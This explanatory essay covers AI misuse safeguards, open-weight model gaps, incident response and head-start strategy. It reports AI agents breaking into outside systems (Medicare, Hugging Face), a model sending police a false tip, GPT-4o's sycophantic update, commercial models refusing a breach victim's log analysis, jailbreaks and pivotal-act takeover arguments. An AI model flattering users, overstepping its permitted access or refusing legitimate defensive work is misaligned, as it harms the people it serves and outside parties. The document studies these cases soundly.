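People who favour open weights also worry about what would happen without them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnosing diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sees a danger in a few companies owning technology that everyone else has to rent. Open weights also help defenders. A hospital, for example, can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its network without sending the details to an outside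 company. These are good reasons to publish many models, but a model that rivals the best closed models at hacking poses very different risks from a phone-sized one that diagnoses leaves.

### How long the closed models' lead lasts

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (3 December 2026) calculated how long open-weight models had taken to match earlier scores by the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its overall capability index.

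The gap is wider in some subjects. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In July, AISI measured a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure does not mean the gap is widening again.

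The risk of misuse depends less on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones than on whether they are good enough to help an attacker. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, already considers them "extremely useful" for organising various kinds of cyberattack. In biology, an open-weight model a full year behind would by May 2026 have reached the general level of the model that led Anthropic to introduce stronger filters. Its skill in biology could still be lower, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a novice blocked by Anthropic's filters could not get help elsewhere.

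### What filtering the training data can still do

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that survive the release of the weights, because anyone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge must teach it from scratch. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

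Casper and colleagues find the evidence more mixed. Filtering has greatly reduced what some models know about biological threats, but one version made little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. It seems to work best when a developer removes material on a whole scientific field, and less well on niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also threw out many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that the filter failed or removed too much until a long training run is over, and may then have to repeat the run.

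Filtering may be much less useful against hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. Filtering also does not stop a user from supplying the missing information. A model that never read about a dangerous technique may still be able to reason about a document that someone gives it. Finding the right documents and knowing which to trust takes some expertise, which is an obstacle for a novice but much less of one for an expert.

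Some open-weight developers take further precautions. Z.AI, for example, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. But these precautions cover only the developer's own models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that if one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can freely release a similar one with minimal evaluation.

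### A worked example

An invented example shows how much displacement can matter. Suppose people successfully misuse AI models 1,000 times a year, and 400 of those cases involve one developer's models. If the developer adds safeguards that block 95% of its cases, it blocks 380, which cuts total misuse by 38% before counting blocked users who succeed with other models.

If 80% of the blocked users try another developer's model, that makes 304 people. If 70% of them succeed there, about 213 cases come back. The safeguards have really prevented about 167 cases, so the net cut is about 17%. As a formula,

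*net cut = s × b × (1 − d × q)*

where *s* is the developer's share of misuse, *b* is the fraction it blocks, *d* is the fraction of blocked users who try elsewhere and *q* is the fraction of those who succeed. In this case the result is 0.38 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.17.

| Situation | Developer's share | Blocked | Try elsewhere | Succeed there | Net cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 95% | 80% | 70% | 17% |
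| The developer improves its safeguards | 40% | 99% | 80% | 70% | 17% |
| Most blocked users give up | 40% | 95% | 20% | 70% | 33% |
| Other models are well protected | 40% | 95% | 80% | 10% | 35% |
| An equally good open-weight model is available | 40% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 4% |
| The developer has few users | 5% | 95% | 80% | 70% | 2% |
| The developer is far ahead of its rivals | 90% | 95% | 80% | 10% | 79% |

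One developer's safeguards matter most when its model can do something harmful that others cannot, because almost everyone who wants that help has to go to that developer, and the people it blocks find nothing as good elsewhere. Safeguards also matter a lot against casual misuse, because many blocked users never look for another model. They matter least against a determined attacker who can download an equally capable model.

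Once a developer's safeguards are good, improving them further achieves little. Raising their effectiveness from 95% to 99% increases the net reduction in misuse by less than one percentage point. If the developer instead helped its rivals improve their safeguards, so that 60% of displaced users succeeded rather than 70%, the net reduction would rise by three points, to about 20%. A developer with safeguards this strong might therefore prevent more misuse by sharing its methods than by improving its own safeguards.

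The formula treats every successful misuse as equally harmful, so it overstates the harm from displacement if the other model is less capable. If each displaced attack did only half as much damage, harm in the starting case would fall by 27% rather than 17%. The formula also assumes that each blocked user tries only once more, but persistent attackers may try many times.

Misuse falls much more if every developer adopts the same safeguards. If each developer blocks 95% of misuse, a displaced user's chance of success falls from 70% to 3.5%, and total misuse falls by about 92%. But if one developer publishes a capable open-weight model, and displaced users succeed with it 70% of the time, the reduction is only about 42%, even though every other developer's safeguards work as well as before.

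## Finding and fixing harm after release

Some faults in an AI model appear only once many people use it. Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI in steps, watching how people use it and correcting problems before the next step. Supporters say small steps also give schools, employers and governments time to adjust.

In an early case, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this as the standard example of staged release. Anyone could download the released versions, so OpenAI could hold back the next version but could not withdraw the earlier ones. Developers that keep their models on their own servers can do both.

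### From first signal to repair

Suppose a bank finds that a chatbot is giving customers a fraudster's phone number instead of the bank's helpline. The bank complains to the developer, whose staff trace the number to a fake web page that the chatbot has been using as a source. They block the page and check a sample of new answers for the right number. They also tell the bank, so it can warn its customers, and alert other developers, whose chatbots may be using the same page. In a case of deliberate misuse, the developer might ban an account instead. If the fault lies in the model, the developer might retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

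If a harm happens at a steady rate, the number of harmful events before the repair is

*events = events per day × (days to detect + days to repair)*

If a problem causes 10 harmful events a day, a developer that takes 30 days to detect it and 5 to repair it allows 350 events. If the developer detects it in 3 days and still takes 5 to repair it, 80 events occur.

| Days to detect | Days to repair | Events at a steady 10 a day | Events if the daily number grows by 10% a day |
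|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 350 | about 2,710 |
| 30 | 1 | 310 | about 1,820 |
| 3 | 5 | 80 | about 114 |

If harmful events occur at a steady rate, cutting the repair time from five days to one prevents only 40 of them, because most of the delay is in detection. Delay does far more damage when a harm spreads, as when fraudsters copy a method that works. The last few days then have the most events, so the same faster repair prevents about a third of the total.

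Repairs are often incomplete too. If a change to the model stops 65% of the events, the remaining 3.5 a day add another 350 in 100 days.

### A fault that took days to fix

OpenAI responded quickly when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

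Before release, the update scored well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them. OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

One likely cause was that OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers in training, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this change and others, which had each looked helpful on their own, together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. A trial that measured whether users liked the update was therefore poorly suited to finding the problem.

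OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good. Supporters of iterative deployment hope for this kind of lasting improvement. But restoring the old model could not undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had encouraged impulsive actions, and five days is long enough for someone to quit a job or stop taking a medicine.

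### A problem with no good version to restore

OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for very personal advice. Some of them were in serious distress, and older models handled such conversations worse than newer ones, so OpenAI could not solve this problem by returning to an earlier model.

In September 2025, OpenAI began using its reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently, to handle some conversations that showed acute distress (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates a broader update of ChatGPT's default model to 3 October, five months after the company explained the flattery. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common these conversations were and how much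 the update had helped.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad answers in real use | Fall in bad answers as judged by clinicians | Failures on an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 73% → 8% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 23% → 9% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 3% |

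A "bad answer" here is one that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reports that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. Of that number, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000, with some people in more than one group.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how OpenAI measured it. For emotional attachment, the clinicians found 42% fewer bad answers than with GPT-4o, while failures on the automated test fell by 94% compared with the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians reached the same verdict on only 71% to 77% of answers. OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for both evaluations, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use.

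These figures are evidence of progress, but they come from OpenAI, which wrote the guidelines, built the tests and recruited the clinicians. They also measure what ChatGPT wrote rather than what happened to the person afterwards. A better answer is probably safer, but a developer rarely learns whether someone called a helpline. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly and that later measurements may not be comparable, which would make it hard to tell whether the improvement has lasted.

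### Attackers who adapt

People who misuse a model change their methods when something stops working, unlike a fault in the model, which stays the same until the developer repairs it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company links to Russian state espionage, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. The group used AI to monitor whether security products could detect its hacking tools and to rebuild the ones they detected, and much of this process was automatic.

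In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, stole a key that gave a legitimate customer access to AI services. One of them used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such misuse can be hard to spot because the requests seem to come from the customer. Three weeks is also a very long time in this kind of crime. In one of the group's thefts, the attackers began copying data in bulk within hours of first gaining access, so a developer that closed the account the next day would have been too late to prevent it.

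Anthropic stopped the activity it found, used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared some of what it learned with authorities and other companies. Its report can help another developer recognise a similar attack, but it reveals little about how much misuse the company misses. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and a rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

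Campaigns that use several models are especially hard to detect. Suppose fraudsters use one company's chatbot to write friendly messages, another's to translate them and a third's to build a website. They then create fake photographs with an open-weight model on their own computer. Each company gets a request that many honest people also make, and no company knows about the photographs. If one company bans the fraudsters' account, they only have to replace one step.

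Splitting the work across developers can also keep every account below the level that prompts an investigation. If each developer investigates any account that makes 50 suspicious requests in a month, a group can make 90 without being investigated by sending 30 to each of three developers. The developers would have to combine their records to find the pattern.

Even combined records would leave out open-weight models that people run privately. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Hidden marks can help investigators trace AI-generated pictures and text to their source, but people can remove or forge the marks fairly easily.

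### When nobody outside notices

Some of the slowest responses in 2026 involved models that companies were testing or using internally. Staged release offers little protection in these cases. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, can affect outsiders as soon as it has internet access, even if no customer has used it.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, another 29 days later. The email went to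 an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of OpenAI. The government was slow too, but its delay was nine days, compared with OpenAI's 83. Searching billions of runs takes time, so the first 54 days are easier to excuse than the next 29, although OpenAI may have needed some of those 29 to work out what the agent had done. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Even so, Services Australia could not fix a weakness it did not know about, and someone with worse intentions might have found it that summer.

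The other slow case began on 18 July, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of the tip 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The tip was in the website's records, marked as spam, and had never reached an investigator.

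Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the company said it was changing its training to make them less likely. That description is fair for this tip, which nobody read because the website's spam filter kept it from detectives long before Anthropic told anyone. A more convincing tip might have led them to an innocent person.

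Neither Services Australia nor the police had noticed anything, so both depended on the developer to find the incident in its own records, which can be very difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some relevant records. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

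Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic started looking for its own incidents after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Without another developer's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken even longer to find the incidents.

### A victim that commercial models would not help

Hugging Face itself detected the break-in in July 2026 and wanted an AI model to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

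Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers had delayed Hugging Face, the victim, while the attacker had worked without such restrictions.

On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of an attack on its systems by an AI model it could not yet identify. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the model was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had been testing the unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done to its systems but needed OpenAI to identify the source.

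Hugging Face does not object to safeguards on commercial models. It advises organisations to choose a capable model in advance and keep it ready on their own servers. That is realistic for a technology company but much less so for a small hospital. Vetting security teams in advance would also help, although a victim that applies only after an attack has begun will lose time.

### Which harms a developer can fix this way

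A developer can learn from a harm only if someone notices it and connects it to the model. Users could see ChatGPT's flattery and complain about it. But if an AI screening tool unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never know the employer used it.

The harm also has to be frequent enough to measure. With more than a million users a week showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI could estimate within weeks whether its update had improved ChatGPT's answers. It could not do the same for a rare catastrophe. Even at the top of Anthropic's range for novel biological weapons, a 1 in 50 chance of disaster per decade, a decade would have a 98% chance of passing without a disaster, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence that the safeguards were good enough.

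Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that small incidents warn of large ones. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses, and developers can learn from the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip in the same way. This works when the small incidents have the same causes as the large ones. A false tip may reveal that an agent tends to ignore restrictions, which would be dangerous in a more powerful agent, but it is little evidence of whether a terrorist could get help with a pathogen.

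Some harms are permanent by the time the developer learns of them. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of ChatGPT in a day, but no developer can take back data that criminals have copied and sold.

The repair must also be faster than the harm. A developer that needs a week to retrain a model can still help someone who is becoming dependent on it over several months, but if a theft is over in three hours, the developer can only try to prevent the next one.

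## What a developer can do with a head start

The first developer to reach a dangerous capability has a head start that ends in stages. A rival company may match the capability within weeks, and the public may get a version with safeguards some months later. Eventually, anyone may be able to get it from an open-weight model. AISI describes the wait for an open-weight equivalent as preparation time for defenders.

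During its head start, the developer can withhold the model or share it with people who can fix the weaknesses it would expose. A far more drastic proposal is for a developer with a large enough lead to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.

### When withholding helps

Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get something as good. Commey builds a mathematical model of the decision to withhold around this point. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the AI model, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly depend on public access. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, may also have no alternative.

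| Variable | Meaning | Commey's illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*<sub>S</sub> | How fast sophisticated attackers find a substitute | 0.95 a year, an average wait of 1.05 years |
| *λ*<sub>D</sub> | How fast defenders find one | 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years |
| *q*<sub>S</sub>, *q*<sub>D</sub> | How much the capability adds to attackers and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| *n* | How widely defenders benefit | 0.18 if withheld, 0.48 with early access for some, 1 if published |
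| *m* | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers after publication | 0.62 without safeguards |
| *I* | One-off cost of releasing copies nobody can recall | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |
| *ρ* | How heavily the model discounts the future | 0.35 a year |

At these rates, after a year of withholding the model, there is a 61% chance that sophisticated attackers have a substitute and a 50% chance that defenders do, so withholding has delayed the defenders more. It may still be worthwhile because it also keeps the model from opportunistic attackers.

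In the simplest version of the model, the choice between withholding and publishing the weights comes down to two totals. Let *K* be the harm sophisticated attackers would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let *N* be everything else that publication would bring: the gains to defenders and ordinary users, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of copies nobody can recall. Withholding does more good than harm if

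*K × ρ / (ρ + λ*<sub>S</sub>*) > N*

The left side is the harm that the delay prevents. It shrinks as attackers find substitutes faster. Suppose *K* is 100 and *N* is 40, in arbitrary units.

| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Harm prevented by withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 64 | Withhold |
| 1.05 years | 27 | Publish |
| 3 months | 8 | Publish |

The break-even point is about 1.9 years. If opportunistic attackers were more destructive, so that *N* was only 10, the break-even point would fall to about four months, and withholding would also be the better choice in the middle case. If *N* were negative, withholding would always be better.

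Commey's full model adds the option of giving selected defenders early access before publication. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access in 31%, permanent withholding in 18% and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Widening that range raised permanent withholding to 32%. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long real attackers take to find a substitute.

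The developer's own interests may also distort the decision. A company that withholds its weights keeps its subscription income whether or not the delay protects anyone. Publishing them may bring it more users, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Commey therefore warns that the developer's interests are a poor guide to what is best for society.

### Giving defenders early access

The clearest example of a head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working methods of breaking into a system through a flaw) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic didn't release it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Cisco and Cloudflare, so they could find and repair flaws before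 attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Repairs were much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

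| Serious open-source flaws by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some nobody had checked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so more patches were on the way. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The model had made it easy to find flaws, but people still had to check each one, design a repair and persuade users to install it.

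In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

It is hard to know how many of the flaws would have been missed without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports much stronger evidence of a leap in building exploits than in finding flaws. Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and a cheaper model might also have found many of the flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a very heavily checked piece of software.

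### How much time Anthropic gained

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. AISI soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable as Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By 7 May, OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

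Some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests too easy to show a difference between the two models. On a broader set of tests, Epoch AI estimated that the version defenders received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic therefore had a lead of perhaps four months in the hardest work, and almost none in many simpler tasks.

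On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Its safeguards block hacking requests, including many that defenders would make. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did.

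Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government appeared to be worried about a jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July.

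The head start over attackers ended, at the latest, when a comparable model became free to download. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, concludes that the model could build complete exploits much as Mythos Preview did. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one arrived in less than three months.

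Even so, GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Counted back from August, that would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models slightly older than Mythos Preview.

Project Glasswing's first partners therefore had about four months before attackers could download something similar. Whether that was enough depends on how fast they worked. Commey's model gives a rough way to judge it. If attackers need *A* months on average to find a substitute, and a defender needs *D* months on average to put protection in place, the chance that the defender finishes first is

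*A / (A + D)*

If *A* is four months, an organisation that needs two weeks has about a 90% chance of finishing first, while one that needs six months has a 40% chance. A planned public release in the meantime would lower both chances. The formula treats both times as highly variable, which may not be accurate for an organisation with a fixed repair schedule.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared US technology firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

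That last figure overstates the improvement, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 6 flaws out of 100 one year and 6 out of 300 the next, the share falls from 6% to 2% without any drop in attacks. Mosk's results are good evidence that the firms found many more flaws without giving attackers new openings, but weaker evidence that early access reduced attacks. Some of the repaired flaws might have led to attacks later, however, had they been left alone.

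The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published the model in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible damage. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. The calm after GLM-5.3's release is also weak evidence of what would have happened in April, because by August defenders had already had four months to prepare.

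The outcome also depended on who was ahead. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both companies would probably have acted much as Anthropic did. It predicts that if a Chinese laboratory had developed the capability first, the Chinese government would have taken it for covert use, and that a US military project would have turned it into a weapon. These are guesses, but a plan that relies on a head start also relies on the leader wanting to share it.

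### Using a lead to stop everyone else

Some people worried about human extinction think a few months of preparation would not prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who helped found the field of AI safety, set out their argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Suppose one careful developer builds an AI far more capable than people and keeps it under control. Other developers will soon be able to build one too, and eventually somebody will build one that escapes control and kills everyone. The first developer cannot prevent this just by being careful with its own system.

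Yudkowsky concludes that the leading developer must use its AI to perform a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, which he offers to illustrate the necessary scale rather than as a plan. A pivotal act would turn a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one, because safety would then depend only on how careful the leader is.

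In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, objected to a private group planning to stop dangerous AI projects by force, though he accepts that the world may need to stop them. Nobody chose that group, and the people whose property it would destroy have no say in judging whether its fears are justified or its AI is safe.

He also thinks such a plan does damage long before anyone can carry it out. Rivals and governments that learn of it have good reason to feel threatened. They may race to build their own AI first, refuse to share safety research or try to shut the company down. The company's employees have to wonder who will control the system and whether colleagues prepared to coerce the rest of the world would also coerce them. Keeping the plan secret would help little, because it would make the company harder to trust and alarm people more when they eventually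 found out.

Finally, Critch objects that even if the world must stop unsafe projects, the first developer need not be the one to do it. It could instead show outsiders what its system can do and help governments act on the evidence. He prefers a process involving many institutions to one institution acting alone.

Supporters of a pivotal act can reply that governments may be too slow, or may see the evidence and still disagree. The idea appeals most to people who have given up on persuasion. But the less a company can persuade others, the more resistance it should expect, and it would be relying on an untested AI to overcome it without a serious mistake. Critch's objections seem stronger to me for any developer likely to exist soon. Anthropic's lead in 2026 lasted months and covered one set of skills, and a letter from the government was enough to take its best models offline.

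### Building defences outside AI companies

A temporary head start has to leave behind something that still protects people after it ends. Most of that protection is outside the developer's control. Software companies write patches, but hospitals and households have to install them. In biology, much depends on the companies that make DNA to order.

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a DNA synthesis company and receive the material by post. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. If there is a close match, a specialist examines the order, and the company checks who the customer is and why they want it. Screening can stop an order no matter which AI model the customer used, if any, so it is a useful second barrier when a model's safeguards fail.

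The weakness of screening DNA orders is that a blocked customer can try a company that doesn't screen. Someone might also split a dangerous sequence across several suppliers, or redesign it so it no longer resembles anything in the screening database. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in a study led by Microsoft and published in *Science*, used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers ran these tests on computers and did not make the proteins.

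Jamie Bernardi and colleagues proposed a general framework for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Restrictions on models become harder to maintain as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation leaves the model unchanged and intervenes later, at one of three points.

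| Point of intervention | Purpose | Example: an AI-assisted attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before harmful use | Avoid it | Police make such attacks riskier for criminals |
| Between use and first harm | Defend against it | The hospital patches its software |
| After the first harm | Limit the damage | Staff restore records from backups and treat patients with paper notes |

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle in which people assess new risks, choose responses and carry them out, then start again as AI changes. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. This fits the Mythos case, where the time gained by the restriction was used for repairs.

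Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more emphasis on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They doubt that anyone can keep a capability from spreading once many groups know how to build it. A serious attempt would need intrusive controls and leave a few companies in charge of the technology. If everyone then depended on those companies' models, one fault or break-in could affect every user at once.

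Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information it needs to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email about an unpaid invoice may come from an accountant or a fraudster. The email provider can see that the sender is new, that thousands of people received the same message and that the link leads to a fake bank. They would therefore put most defences against misuse where the harm would occur. They point out that defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

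### Attacks that outpace defence

However, attackers may benefit from AI sooner than defenders. If organisations adopt new tools slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, a hospital's security department will too. A criminal gang can adopt them faster because it has no procurement rules and doesn't care if its experiments crash other people's computers.

Publishing a repair can even help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends the finished update to its 200 million users. GLM-5.3 used those changes to identify the flaws they repaired and built attacks on versions that still had those flaws. It succeeded against six recent releases. An attack that could read users' files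 when they simply opened a web page cost about $1,000 in computing.

Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Mozilla could shorten the gap by sending out updates sooner, but many organisations cannot move that fast. A hospital scanner may need new safety checks after every software change, and some old devices no longer receive updates.

Biological threats are even harder to defend against, because a new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution, while a software company can send a repair around the world in a day. If a disease spreads quickly, preventing the first infection is much better than recovering afterwards. The case for restricting models is therefore much stronger for biology than for fraudulent emails, and a longer head start is worth more.

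Narayanan and Kapoor can answer, rightly, that society needs the defences in any case because restrictions will eventually fail. A developer still has to decide whether to release a model this month, and that decision should depend on how far the defences have got. Commey suggests tying each release to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them, rather than to a date.

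Expert opinion has moved towards resilience, though experts still support restrictions. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes resilience a separate research area, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its priorities include worldwide screening of DNA orders.

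### Who pays for the defences

Someone has to pay for this work, and free-riding is a problem here too. A patch to a free software library protects every bank and hospital that uses it, whether or not they helped pay for it, and the volunteer who maintains the library may get nothing in return.

Developers have paid for some of the work. By August 2026 Anthropic had given $4 million to open-source security organisations, and it announced a further $35 million in credits in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The credits pay for using Claude, which helps find flaws and draft repairs, but they do not directly pay for maintainers' time to check the results, which was the bottleneck in May. The credits also bring Anthropic customers. That is no reason to refuse them, but it may steer the spending towards problems Anthropic's product can solve.

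A DNA supplier that screens its orders pays for the screening itself and may lose customers to a cheaper rival that does none, while almost all the benefit goes to the public. An AI company's good intentions cannot change those incentives.

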